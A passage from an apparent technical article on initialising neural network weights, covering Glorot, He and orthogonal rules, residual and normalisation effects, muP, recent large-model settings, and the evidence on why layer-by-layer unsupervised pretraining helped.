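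For layers of equal width, Glorot's rule gives the weights a variance of $1/n_{\text{in}}$, which with rectifiers halves the signal's variance at every layer. The signal's standard deviation falls by a factor of about 2,000 over 22 layers and about 33,000 over 30. He and colleagues tested both depths on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At 22 layers, both rules worked, but the error began to fall sooner with He's. At 30 layers, the network trained with He's rule, but with Glorot's its gradients vanished and it did not learn at all.

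He and colleagues also compared the two rules on a 14-layer network that either could train. The error was 33.90% with Glorot's rule and 33.82% with their own, and they saw no clear advantage for either. If better-scaled weights led to better minima, one would expect a clear difference. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that the rule mainly determines whether a network trains and how soon it starts to improve.

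The 30-layer network could be trained, but its error was 38.56%, clearly worse than the 14-layer network's. He and colleagues speculated that stacking more layers was the wrong way to add depth or that the task was not complex enough to benefit.

The analysis by He and colleagues also explained an earlier failure. Many image networks of the time drew their initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer, whatever its width. He and colleagues calculated that in a network with ten convolutional layers designed by the VGG team, another image-recognition group, this would make the gradient reaching the second layer about 17,000 times smaller than with their own rule. The VGG team had worked around the problem by training a shallower network first and using its weights to initialise the deeper ones.

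Neither rule is necessarily the best choice, even for a small network. In *Optimal Initialization Scale for Neural Networks with Locally Quadratic Loss Landscapes*, Horii and Has (2025) derived an upper bound on the final loss and found that this bound is lowest when the variance of the initial weights equals the mean squared weight at the end of training. On MNIST, small, fully connected networks that met this condition had lower training loss and higher test accuracy than networks initialised with He's rule. But He's rule was the best of those tested for a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The condition is hard to apply because the final size of the weights is unknown before training and depends on the initialisation.

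### Orthogonal weights

Weights that preserve the average strength of a signal can still shrink some signals and stretch others. For example, a large square matrix of independent random weights with variance $1/n$ has singular values from nearly 0 to about 2. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found that a product of many such matrices preserves the length of a typical signal, but most of the product's singular values are tiny and a few are very large. An error signal that passes through such a network survives in a few directions and almost vanishes in the rest.

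Their remedy was to start each layer with a random orthogonal matrix, which satisfies $W^{\mathsf T}W = I$. Such a matrix rotates or reflects a signal without changing its length, so all its singular values are 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a linear network initialised this way preserves the length of every signal at any depth.

Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on MNIST, tuning the learning rate separately for each depth. The number of steps needed to reach a fixed training error grew with depth under Glorot's scaling but hardly changed with orthogonal weights. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, published in 2020, proved that gradient descent converges faster in such networks from orthogonal starts than from Gaussian ones. Kawaguchi showed that linear networks have no poor local minima,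 so these differences can only be in training speed.

The advantage is smaller in practice, and Saxe and colleagues found only a modest difference at around six layers, a typical depth at the time. Activation functions also distort signals, so orthogonal weights don't guarantee that a nonlinear network preserves them. Saxe and colleagues showed that in tanh networks the signal dies out with depth if the overall scale of the weights is below a critical value, and persists indefinitely if it is above that value.

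Rectifiers also raise the problem of dead units. Lee, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Optimized Weight Initialization on the Stiefel Manifold for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, pointed out that Glorot, He and standard orthogonal initialisation control the size of units' weighted input sums but not necessarily their average. Rectifier outputs are never negative, so if a layer's weights add up to a large positive number, its weighted input sums tend to be positive and fewer units output zero.

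Lee and colleagues tried each of 5,000 random orthogonal matrices as the middle layer of a small digit classifier. They trained each version on only one image per digit and averaged its accuracy over 100 trials. The sum of the matrix's entries had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy. With so little training data, the initial weights have an unusually large influence, so this correlation is probably not a good guide to ordinary training. They then derived orthogonal matrices with the largest possible sum, which worked well in deep networks on small tasks and when labelled examples were scarce.

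A comparison from a different setting suggests that the choice among these schemes often matters little. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) tested uniform, He, Glorot and orthogonal initialisation in small networks attached to a language model to adapt it efficiently to a new task. On one classification task, the schemes differed by no more than the variation between runs. The overall scale of the weights had a clearer effect. Accuracy was poor with very small weights, rose to a plateau at moderate sizes and fell again at the largest.

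### Residual branches

Very deep networks now use residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input. A block computes $h + F(h)$, where $F$ is the branch and the running sum $h$ is the residual stream. On the backward pass, the error signal can travel down the stream without passing through the weights of every branch. This removes the main cause of vanishing gradients, but the additions can make the signal grow.

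Suppose that the output of each branch has the same variance as its input and is uncorrelated with it. Each addition then doubles the variance of the stream, and 24 additions multiply it by about 17 million. If each branch first rescales its input to a variance of 1, it adds a variance of 1 to the stream, so a stream that starts with a variance of 1 reaches 25 after 24 additions. Also dividing the last weights in each branch by $\sqrt{24}$ reduces the variance that each branch adds to $1/24$, so the variance of the stream only doubles over the whole network.

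The language model GPT-2 uses this scaling. It is a transformer, and each of its blocks has an attention branch, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward branch. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) reproduced the smallest version, which has 12 blocks and therefore 24 branches. Most weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02, but those whose output is added to the residual stream start at $0.02/\sqrt{24}$, or about 0.004.

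The final weights of each residual branch can even start at zero. In a network without residual connections, this would block the error signal, but the residual stream carries the signal past the branch. The final weights still receive a gradient because their inputs are not zero, and once they have changed, the rest of the branch begins to learn too. In *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026), language models whose output weights started at zero reached a lower loss than models initialised with a standard deviation of 0.02.

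The evidence on scaling is mixed, however. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a large model, compares two test models, one with scaled output layers and one with the same standard deviation throughout. The second had a smoother loss curve and fewer sudden jumps in the gradient. Given the other safeguards in a modern transformer, scaling the branches seems useful but not required.

A network with good starting values can still become unstable if it learns to amplify its own residual stream. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, studied a design that replaces the single stream with several that the network learns to mix. According to *mHC* (2025), unrestricted mixing caused severe instability because the input no longer had an unaltered path through the network. The company's later model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), restricts the mixing to matrices whose entries are non-negative and whose rows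 and columns each sum to 1. Such matrices cannot amplify a signal, and neither can their products. Unlike a rule for the starting weights, this restriction holds throughout training.

### Normalisation layers

A normalisation layer rescales signals while the network runs, so the starting weights no longer have to keep them at the right size. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values across a mini-batch, and layer normalisation rescales the values of all the units in a layer for a single example. Many language models use a simpler version of the latter called RMSNorm. It divides the signals $h_1, \dots, h_d$ in a layer by their root mean square,

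$$\hat h_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $g_i$ is a trainable gain and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If a linear layer without biases feeds straight into RMSNorm, doubling all its weights leaves the normalised output almost unchanged. This stops changes in scale from compounding across layers, which Glorot's rule was designed to prevent, but the initial size of the weights still affects how fast the layer learns. Doubling the weights roughly halves the gradient, so a step of gradient descent changes them by only about a quarter as much relative to their size. With Adam, whose steps depend little on the size of the gradient, the relative change is about half as large.

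The constant $\epsilon$ can also interfere with normalisation. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared an initial standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$ with the much smaller $1/n_{\text{in}}$. At a width of 2,048, they estimated that the mean square of the signals would be about $5 \times 10^{-4}$ with the larger weights and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ with the smaller ones. A common value for $\epsilon$ is $10^{-5}$, which dominates the sum under the square root when the weights are smaller, so RMSNorm no longer restores the signal to its normal size. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, reducing $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$ lowered the loss by 0.038 with the smaller initial weights and by only 0.001 with the larger ones.

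### Scaling with width

Glorot's rule keeps signals steady in a network of any width, but only before training. The effect of the first update depends on width. A unit with $n$ inputs starts with random weights of size about $1/\sqrt{n}$, whose contributions have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so its total is about 1. The weight changes made by training line up with the input signals, so their contributions add instead of cancelling. If Adam changes every weight by about $\eta$, the total changes by about $n\eta$. Widening a layer from 256 to 4,096 units therefore makes the same learning rate change the totals in the next layer about 16 times as much.

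Maximal update parametrisation, or muP, corrects for this. Yang and Hu introduced it as a rule for how the starting weights and the learning rate should change with width (*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, 2025). With Adam, it divides the learning rate of hidden layers by their width, which keeps the relative size of the updates steady (*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, 2026). It also rescales individual layers so that the learned features neither stop changing nor blow up as the network gets wider.

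The main benefit of muP is that developers can tune a small model and reuse its settings in a large one. In the best-known test, which *σTransfer* (2026) describes, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The search used about 7% as much compute as one training run of the large model. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) lists learning rates, initialisation scales and momentum among the settings that transfer, but muP does not guarantee that the best batch size or length of training will carry over.

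The transfer has other limits. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), longer runs needed a smaller peak learning rate even with muP. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which the transfer worked mainly early in training unless weight decay was also adjusted. The original rule covers only width, but large models are also deeper. CompleteP, which *MuCon* (2026) describes, extends the rule to depth. These rules set the initialisation and the training procedure together, which makes sense because the result depends on both.

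### What large models use in 2025 and 2026

Glorot's original rule is still in use. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) applied it in its language-model experiments, using the average of the numbers of inputs and outputs, as in 2010. The largest models with published details tend to use a normal distribution with a simpler rule for its spread.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that all 671 billion of the model's weights were initialised with a standard deviation of 0.006. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) initialised the 400-billion-weight Trinity Large with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width of the model, and cut off the distribution at three standard deviations. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) used $1/\sqrt{2.5d}$ inside the blocks, to keep them stable, and the larger $1/\sqrt{d}$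 for the input and output embeddings.

For a square layer of width $d$, Glorot's rule gives a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which makes it easy to compare these choices:

| Rule or model | Width | Standard deviation | Relative to Glorot's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glorot's rule | any | $1/\sqrt{d}$ | 1.00 |
| Loopie models, inside blocks | any | $1/\sqrt{2.5d}$ | 0.63 |
| Rule before 2010 | any | $1/\sqrt{3d}$ | 0.58 |
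| GPT-2, smallest version | 768 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 0.006 | 0.51 |
| Trinity Large | 3,072 | 0.009 | 0.50 |

These language models start with weights about the same size as those given by the rule that Glorot and Bengio replaced. Weights of this size would make the signal fade in a plain tanh network, but a transformer has residual connections that carry the signal past the weights and normalisation layers that restore its size.

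Trinity Large also uses other parts of the network to do what the starting weights once did. Each branch ends with an RMSNorm, so the initial size of its output depends on the trainable gain and hardly at all on the weights inside the branch. Sirovatka and colleagues started that gain at $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers, which is another form of the residual scaling. They also adjusted the learning rate to the shape of each weight matrix and found that the best rate then carried over between widths. The model trained without sudden jumps in the loss, but with so many safeguards at once, nobody can tell how much the starting weights contributed.

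Some evidence suggests that the exact starting size of the weights matters little in the long run. In *PanGu-π Pro* (2024), language models initialised with different standard deviations had weights with similar standard deviations after pretraining, though this does not imply that the networks themselves were similar. Varying the initial standard deviation with depth was only marginally better than keeping it constant.

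Hang and colleagues found a larger effect with far smaller initial weights. At first, the advantage seemed to disappear with scale, as the smaller weights lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion weights but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. After they reduced $\epsilon$ and changed the attention mechanism, the advantage persisted as the models grew. The 1.5-billion-weight model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 22.5% to 25.0%. Reducing the initial weights even further increased the loss, because the branches then contributed too little to the stream. It remains uncertain whether the largest models would benefit, because these models are hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3 and several of the scores were close to chance. Any benefit is unlikely to come from better signal flow at the first step. Hang and colleagues attribute the gain to a change in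 the kind of solution that training finds.

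## Layer-by-layer unsupervised pretraining and why it helped

Glorot's and He's rules for starting weights depend only on the widths of a network's layers, not on what it has to learn. Unsupervised pretraining also uses the data, because each layer first learns to capture patterns in unlabelled inputs. By 2010 this approach had produced the best results with deep networks, but nobody was sure why it worked. Pretrained networks may have fitted their training data better, in which case pretraining would help them avoid minima with high training loss. Or they may have fitted it no better but generalised better, in which case pretraining would help them avoid minima that generalise poorly even though their training loss is close to the lowest possible.

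### One layer at a time

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, introduced the layer-by-layer method. For a network with three hidden layers, the version that became standard has four steps:

1. Train the first hidden layer to model the unlabelled inputs.
2. Freeze its weights, pass all the inputs through it, and train the second hidden layer on the outputs as if they were the data.
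3. Freeze the second layer too, and train the third on its outputs.
4. Add an output layer with random weights, unfreeze everything, and train the whole network on labelled examples with backpropagation.

The last step, called fine-tuning, uses the same loss and procedure as training from random weights, but it starts from the pretrained weights.

Hinton and colleagues' own network was a deep belief net, a model that can generate images of digits as well as classify them. Its top layer of 2,000 units was connected both to the layer below and to ten label units, so pretraining that layer already involved labels. They fine-tuned the network with an "up-down" algorithm instead of backpropagation. It misclassified 2.49% of the MNIST test digits after the layer-by-layer phase and 1.25% after fine-tuning. The best ordinary network in their comparison with no built-in knowledge of image geometry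 misclassified 1.51%.

They also had a theoretical argument for stacking layers. If all layers have the same width and each new one starts from suitable weights, training the new layer never lowers a certain lower bound on the probability that the model gives to the data. But this guarantee requires training each layer exactly, and they used a faster approximation. The guarantee also concerns modelling images and does not imply that a classifier built on the same weights will be accurate.

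Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (2007), studied the four-step version for classifiers and found that other kinds of layer could replace Hinton's. Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring Strategies for Training Deep Neural Networks*, extended this work and reported the following errors on MNIST:

| Network and starting weights | Training error | Test error |
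|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, pretrained as restricted Boltzmann machines | 0% | 1.20% |
| Three hidden layers, pretrained as autoencoders | 0% | 1.41% |
| Three hidden layers, pretrained one at a time on labels | 0% | 2.04% |
| Three hidden layers, random | 0.004% | 2.40% |
| One hidden layer, random | 0% | 1.93% |

The third row is a control in which each new layer learned to predict the labels through a temporary output layer, which was then discarded. This helped, but much less than unsupervised pretraining. Larochelle and colleagues suggested that a layer trained on labels keeps only what is immediately useful for predicting them and loses information that later layers could have used.

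### Two ways to train a layer

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a probability model with a layer of inputs $x$ and a layer of hidden units $h$. In the basic version every unit is either 0 or 1, and connections run only between the two layers. The model gives each combination of inputs and hidden units the probability

$$P(x, h) \propto \exp\left(h^{\mathsf T} W x + b^{\mathsf T} x + c^{\mathsf T} h\right),$$

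where $W$ contains the weights and $b$ and $c$ the biases. A combination is more probable if units joined by large positive weights are on together. For a given input, hidden unit $i$ is on with probability

$$P(h_i = 1 \mid x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(c_i + \sum_j W_{ij} x_j\Big).$$

An ordinary sigmoid unit computes its output with the same formula, so the trained weights can be copied directly into a standard network.

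Training tries to make the real inputs more probable. The slope of the log probability with respect to one weight is a difference between two averages,

$$\langle x_j h_i \rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle x_j h_i \rangle_{\text{model}} .$$

The first average measures how often input $j$ and hidden unit $i$ are on together when the inputs are real images. The second measures the same thing for images that the model generates. Calculating the second exactly would involve every possible image, and there are $2^{784}$ black-and-white images of MNIST's size. Contrastive divergence approximates it by starting from a real image, sampling the hidden units, using them to reconstruct the image, and then working out the hidden units again from the reconstruction.

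Suppose a pixel is on in the real image, and a hidden unit is on with probability 0.8. In the reconstruction, the pixel is on with probability 0.6 and the hidden unit with probability 0.7. The products are 0.80 and 0.42, so the weight between the pixel and the hidden unit increases by 0.38 times the learning rate. Once the reconstructions match the data on average, the two products cancel and the weights stop changing.

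The other kind of layer is an autoencoder with a single hidden layer. If that layer is at least as wide as the input, the autoencoder might simply copy the input and learn nothing useful. A denoising autoencoder avoids this by setting a random selection of the inputs to zero. From the damaged input $\tilde x$ it computes a code and a reconstruction,

$$h = \mathrm{sigmoid}(b + W\tilde x), \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{sigmoid}(c + W^{\mathsf T} h),$$

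and its loss compares the reconstruction with the undamaged input:

$$-\sum_j \big[x_j \log \hat x_j + (1 - x_j)\log(1 - \hat x_j)\big].$$

Suppose the noise has erased a pixel in the middle of a pen stroke, where the true value is 1. Reconstructing that pixel as 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while reconstructing it as 0.9 adds only 0.11. The layer can do better than a fixed guess only by using other pixels, so it has to learn which pixel values tend to occur together.

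Unlike an autoencoder, an RBM does not have to preserve the whole input. If one input variable is independent of all the others, its bias can account for it, and the hidden units need not represent it. Larochelle and colleagues suggested that this could be a weakness when a classifier needs the missing information. When they trained each layer with both RBM and autoencoder updates, the test error on MNIST fell to 1.09%.

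### Hundreds of random starts

Most early results came from one or a few random seeds, so it was unclear how much they depended on the seed. Erhan and colleagues studied networks with one to five hidden layers of sigmoid units. They used ten seeds to choose the layer widths, learning rates and other settings for each type of network, then trained networks from up to 400 new seeds.

With pretraining, the average test error on MNIST fell steadily from one hidden layer to four, but rose at five. Without it, the error rose after two layers, and networks with five layers could not be trained. The spread in test error across random seeds stayed about the same up to four layers with pretraining, but grew sharply beyond two layers without it.

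Larochelle and colleagues had found a similar pattern with only 10,000 training images, both on ordinary digits and on digits rotated at random:

| Hidden layers | Digits, random start | Digits, pretrained RBMs | Rotated digits, random start | Rotated digits, pretrained RBMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.14% | 3.17% | 15.22% | 10.47% |
| 2 | 4.03% | 2.74% | 10.63% | 9.54% |
| 3 | 4.24% | 2.71% | 11.98% | 8.80% |
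| 4 | 4.47% | 2.72% | 11.73% | 8.83% |

The margins of error are roughly 0.15 percentage points for ordinary digits and 0.3 for rotated ones, so a third pretrained layer made no clear difference on ordinary digits but helped on the harder rotated ones. Depth itself also seems to have helped. In a separate comparison on the rotated digits, a pretrained network with three layers of 1,000 units had an error of 9.38%, while one with a single layer of 4,000 units had an error of 10.47%, even though the single-layer network had more weights.

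Erhan and colleagues drew their random starting weights from the older uniform rule, which gave the worst results in Glorot and Bengio's comparison when combined with sigmoid units. The baseline for pretraining was therefore weak, and the failure at five layers may be due more to sigmoid units and badly scaled weights than to random starts in general.

### Two groups that never meet

Erhan and colleagues compared networks by their outputs rather than their weights, because networks with different weights can compute the same thing. For example, swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. After each pass through the training data, the researchers joined a network's outputs for all the test images into one list of numbers. They plotted these lists as points on a plane using two methods: t-SNE, which mainly preserves which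 points are close neighbours, and Isomap, which mainly preserves the overall layout.

Erhan and colleagues plotted 50 pretrained networks and 50 that started from random weights, all with two hidden layers. The two groups began and stayed in different regions. The networks in each group moved together for about seven passes through the training data. Then their paths separated and did not come close again, which the researchers took to mean that each network was heading for its own apparent local minimum. The pretrained networks covered a much smaller region and became more alike during training, while the others became less alike.

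A two-dimensional plot of such a high-dimensional space can be misleading, and t-SNE often exaggerates the gaps between groups. But both methods showed the same separation, and in a shorter companion paper Erhan and colleagues stated that no network without pretraining got close to a pretrained one. The groups started apart, as expected, because one had already learned from the images, but training on the same labels did not bring them together. The pretrained networks did not all end in the same place, so pretraining seems to select a region containing many possible end points.

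The learned features also fit the idea that fine-tuning makes fairly local adjustments, although this is a judgement by eye. Erhan and colleagues made pictures of what individual units responded to in a pretrained network. Units in the first layer detected pen strokes, those in the second detected parts of digits, and those in the third detected whole digits. After 7.5 million updates on labelled examples, the first layer looked almost the same as before and the third had changed the most. In a network without pretraining, the second and third layers were harder to interpret and had little in common with the pretrained ones.

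### Are the weights just a better size?

Pretraining makes the weights larger, so it might help simply by putting them in a better range. To test this, Erhan and colleagues made a histogram of the pretrained weights in each layer and another of the biases. They then drew new starting values independently from these histograms. The new weights had the same distribution of sizes as the pretrained ones, but no longer worked together to detect anything. These were the test errors on MNIST, with standard deviations across seeds:

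| Hidden layers | Uniform random weights | Redrawn from the histograms | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81% ± 0.07 | 1.94% ± 0.09 | 1.41% ± 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.77% ± 0.10 | 1.69% ± 0.11 | 1.37% ± 0.09 |

With two hidden layers, the redrawn weights gave 0.08 points of the 0.40-point improvement, a difference that was not statistically significant. With one layer, they did worse than ordinary random weights. For these shallow networks, most of the benefit came from the pattern of the weights rather than their sizes.

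The test is much weaker evidence about deep networks because it stopped at two layers. Badly scaled weights do the most damage when their effects compound over many layers, and pretraining also had its largest advantage in deeper networks. The histograms may not have been a good choice of scale either. They contained more extreme values than a normal distribution, and Erhan and colleagues suspected that drawing independent weights from such a distribution might harm a deep network. Better scaling could therefore still account for a good part of pretraining's benefit at four or five layers.

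### Better optimisation or regularisation?

The other two explanations make different predictions about training error. If pretraining helps optimisation, it should lower training error. If it acts as regularisation, it should favour solutions that generalise well, and training error may be unchanged or even higher.

In 2007, Bengio and colleagues favoured the explanation that pretraining helps optimisation, even though every network, pretrained or not, classified almost all of its training images correctly. They proposed that random lower layers scramble the image but preserve enough information for the top hidden layer and the output layer to memorise the training set. The poor training of the lower layers would therefore not show up in the training error.

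To prevent this, they reduced the top hidden layer to 20 units. Without pretraining, the training error was then 0.59% and the test error 2.2%. With pretraining, they were 0% and about 1.5%. This was weaker evidence for the optimisation explanation than it looked, because they had used early stopping, which ends training when the error on a separate validation set stops improving. A network that stops early may not have reached its lowest possible training error.

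When Erhan and colleagues reran the experiment without early stopping, the order of the training errors reversed. The original result had probably depended on when training stopped, so it no longer supports the view that pretraining helps optimisation.

At the same training loss, pretrained networks had lower test loss than networks without pretraining, which also counts against the idea that pretraining only helps optimisation. If it only helped networks reduce their training loss further, both groups should follow roughly the same curve of test loss against training loss, with the pretrained networks further along it. Instead, the curves differed with one, two and three hidden layers, which is strong evidence that the two groups had found different solutions.

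Erhan and colleagues found further evidence that pretraining acts as a regulariser when they trained networks with 25 to 800 units per layer. Pretraining helped wide networks at every depth but harmed narrow ones, especially when they were shallow. Their explanation is that a narrow layer only has room for the main ways in which the images vary, and these may not be the ones that matter for the task. The thickness and slant of a handwritten digit, for example, affect many pixels but are little help in identifying it. A wide layer can represent these and still have units left for more useful details. The harm to small networks is hard to explain if pretraining only made the loss easier to minimise.

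In another experiment, they pretrained only the bottom one, two or three layers of a three-layer network. The more layers they pretrained, the better the network generalised and the higher its final training error on MNIST, which again looks like regularisation. They had expected the largest gain to come from pretraining the first layer, where error signals are often weak, but it came from the second.

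Ordinary regularisation could not replace pretraining. Erhan and colleagues trained randomly initialised networks with a penalty on either the absolute values of the weights (L1) or their squares (L2). On MNIST, a small penalty helped a little, but far less than pretraining did. This makes sense because these penalties shrink the weights regardless of the data, while pretraining fits them to the particular images.

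### When the data never run out

Regularisation should matter less as the number of labelled examples grows, because the data rule out more of the poor solutions. Erhan and colleagues tested this on InfiniteMNIST, which produces a practically endless supply of digits by distorting the original MNIST images. They trained networks without pretraining on 10 million labelled examples, and gave pretrained networks 2.5 million unsupervised updates followed by 7.5 million updates on labelled examples. They measured the error on each new block of images as it arrived.

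The advantage of pretraining did not shrink as the number of examples grew. Without pretraining, networks with three hidden layers did worse than networks with one, even with this much data. The best amount of L1 or L2 penalty was zero, as expected for ordinary regularisation.

Erhan and colleagues then took two trained networks with one hidden layer, only one of which had been pretrained, and tested them on the 10 million training images in the original order. Both did best on the images they had trained on most recently, but the pretrained network made fewer errors throughout. On MNIST, pretraining had usually raised the training error of networks with more than one hidden layer. Here it lowered the error even on the most recent images, where a constraint on the weights should, if anything, make the fit worse. Erhan and colleagues concluded that pretraining also has an optimisation effect.

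This experiment does not clearly favour optimisation over regularisation. When every training image is new, training error and test error are nearly the same, so a network that generalises better will also tend to have a lower training error. The experiment does rule out the idea that pretraining works like an ordinary penalty whose influence fades as the data grow.

The result itself also warrants caution. Erhan and colleagues used only one seed for InfiniteMNIST, after using hundreds for MNIST. The images, though unlimited in number, were all distortions of the same original digits. The networks without pretraining may still have been improving slowly after 10 million examples, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

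A University of Toronto lecture slide, *Unsupervised “pre-training” also helps for models that have more data*, reports that Ranzato and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 600,000 extra distorted digits and got an error of 0.49% without pretraining and 0.39% with it. The difference is ten of MNIST's 10,000 test images, which could well be chance.

### A penalty that acts only at the start

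To reconcile these results, Erhan and colleagues argued that pretraining is a form of regularisation that works through the starting point alone. They turned their illustrative picture of basins of attraction into a prior distribution over the weights $\theta$. If basin $k$ is a region $R_k$ with volume $v_k$, and a pretrained start lands in it with probability $\pi_k$, the prior is

$$P_{\text{pretrained}}(\theta) = \sum_k \mathbf{1}[\theta \in R_k]\,\frac{\pi_k}{v_k}.$$

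The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\theta \in R_k]$ equals 1 if the weights are in region $k$ and 0 otherwise, so only one term of the sum contributes for any given network. Random initialisation gives a prior of the same form, with $r_k$ in place of $\pi_k$. The pretraining prior corresponds to a regularisation penalty of $-\log P(\theta)$, which is large in regions that pretraining rarely reaches.

The prior is constant within each region, so the penalty has zero slope there and doesn't affect individual training steps. Sampling the starting point from the prior, as pretraining does, is enough to account for the prior. The penalty stays constant as long as training remains in the region where it began.

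An example with made-up numbers shows why more data need not remove the effect. Suppose two basins have the same volume, and pretraining reaches basin A with probability 0.8 and basin B with probability 0.05. The penalty for B is then larger by $\log(0.8/0.05) = 2.77$. If B's loss is lower by 0.001 per training example, a method that weighed the penalty against the total loss would select B after about 2,800 examples. But gradient descent does not compare the two basins, so a network that starts in A and cannot get out will stay there however many examples it trains on.

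The formula therefore works better as a description of the solutions networks reach than as a penalty that training tries to reduce. In the companion paper, Erhan and colleagues described pretraining as an infinite penalty on solutions outside a particular region, which is closer to how pretraining would work if no network could leave that region.

To explain why networks would be unable to escape, Erhan and colleagues relied on their idea that the landscape becomes more rugged as the weights grow. The earliest training examples would then have a lasting influence, and even a network with unlimited data could overfit to them. Pretraining would help because the network would spend this early period learning about the images in general.

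### Replacing a million examples at a time

If early examples have a lasting influence, changing them should affect the finished network more than changing later ones. Erhan and colleagues tested this with a training sequence of 10 million InfiniteMNIST images. They drew ten different versions of the first million images, kept the other nine million fixed, and trained a network on each resulting sequence. They then measured how much the ten trained networks' outputs varied on a fixed set of test images. They repeated the procedure for each later million.

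The early images affected the final outputs more than most of the later ones did, though the influence rose again at the end of the sequence. Erhan and colleagues attributed this rise to the constant learning rate, which gives the latest examples extra weight. With a constant learning rate and a simple bowl-shaped loss, the influence of early examples would fade, so their lasting effect suggests that the shape of the loss landscape matters.

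For pretrained networks, the first quarter of the sequence was unlabelled. Changing the first labelled images after that affected these networks less than changing the first images affected networks without pretraining. Pretraining therefore seems to use up part of the sensitive early period, leaving the network less dependent on which labelled examples come first.

This is the most direct evidence for the proposed mechanism, but it has gaps. The networks had only one hidden layer, while the main puzzle was about deep networks. Variation in the outputs shows that the networks ended up different, but not that they were in separate basins or that some were better than others. The result also complicates the idea that the starting weights alone decide the basin, since the first million labelled examples can apparently still change the outcome, even in a pretrained network.

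### What the experiments left open

Neither regularisation nor optimisation explains all the results. With one hidden layer, pretrained networks reached a lower training loss on MNIST than randomly initialised networks, but with more layers they generally did not. Erhan and colleagues suggested that several pretrained layers lose some information about the labels, which is then hard to recover by fine-tuning. They thought this particularly likely for RBMs, which can ignore inputs that are independent of the rest. But the networks in this experiment had been pretrained as denoising autoencoders, for which the argument is weaker.

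Deep autoencoders with a narrow middle layer are a clearer case of better optimisation. Hinton and Salakhutdinov found in 2006 that pretraining greatly reduced the networks' training error as well as their test error. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the narrow layer makes these networks different from classifiers, but did not test this. The balance between optimisation and regularisation may therefore depend on the task, which would also explain why the same researchers described it differently over time. Bengio and colleagues emphasised optimisation in 2007. The abstract of *The Difficulty of Training Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-Training*, which Erhan and colleagues published in 2009, mentions both effects, and the 2010 papers mainly favour regularisation.

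Pretraining can only help if the structure of the inputs has something to do with the labels, and digits are a favourable case because images of the same digit tend to look alike. Bengio and colleagues also tried a less favourable task, predicting the next month's return on a cotton futures contract from averages of past returns:

| Starting weights | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.2% | 43.0% |
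| Pretrained, RBM for binary inputs | 44.0% | 45.0% |
| Pretrained, RBM for continuous inputs | 35.7% | 35.8% |
| Pretrained, RBM for continuous inputs, first layer also trained on labels | 27.5% | 31.4% |

Pretraining with an unsuitable model of the inputs did not improve test error. A more suitable model reduced both training and test error by several points, and using the labels in training the first layer reduced them further. The large fall in training error looks like an optimisation effect, unlike most of the results on MNIST.

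Larochelle and colleagues found that the choice of input model mattered for images too. They used digits on backgrounds cut from photographs and pretrained the first layer with three kinds of RBM, each based on a different assumption about how pixel values are distributed. The test errors after fine-tuning were 21.36%, 20.29% and 14.34%. These differences are as large as many of the differences between pretrained and random starts, so pretrained starting points vary widely in quality.

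Erhan and colleagues acknowledged that other data might lead to different conclusions, since their experiments used only digits and simple shapes. The choice of baseline is at least as important. Their comparisons included no deep networks with random weights scaled by Glorot's rule, and no networks of rectifiers. The experiments show that pretraining improved on the random initialisation used at the time, but not how much of that improvement would remain with better random initialisation.

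## Pretrained and random starting weights since 2010

The randomly initialised networks of Erhan and colleagues combined the old uniform rule with sigmoid units, which together weaken the error signal as it passes down the network. With layers of equal width, each step down multiplies the signal's variance by $n\,\mathrm{Var}(W)$, which is 1/3 under the old rule, and by the square of the activation function's slope, which is at most 1/16 for a sigmoid. The variance therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 48 per step. Over the four steps from the fifth hidden layer to the first, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of at least $48^2$, or about 2,300. With tanh units, the factor is about 9 under the old rule and 1 under Glorot's. With sigmoid units and Glorot's rule it would still be 256, so better weights alone would not have made the comparison fair.

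Glorot and Bengio made a fairer comparison on Shapeset, plotting the test error of their networks alongside that of a network pretrained with denoising autoencoders. They concluded that keeping signals steady from layer to layer removes "a good part of the discrepancy" between purely supervised and pretrained networks, which implies that pretrained networks still performed better. They also noted that the top hidden layer of pretrained sigmoid networks does not saturate early, so pretraining was partly fixing a problem that tanh networks do not have.

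### Training error in deep autoencoders

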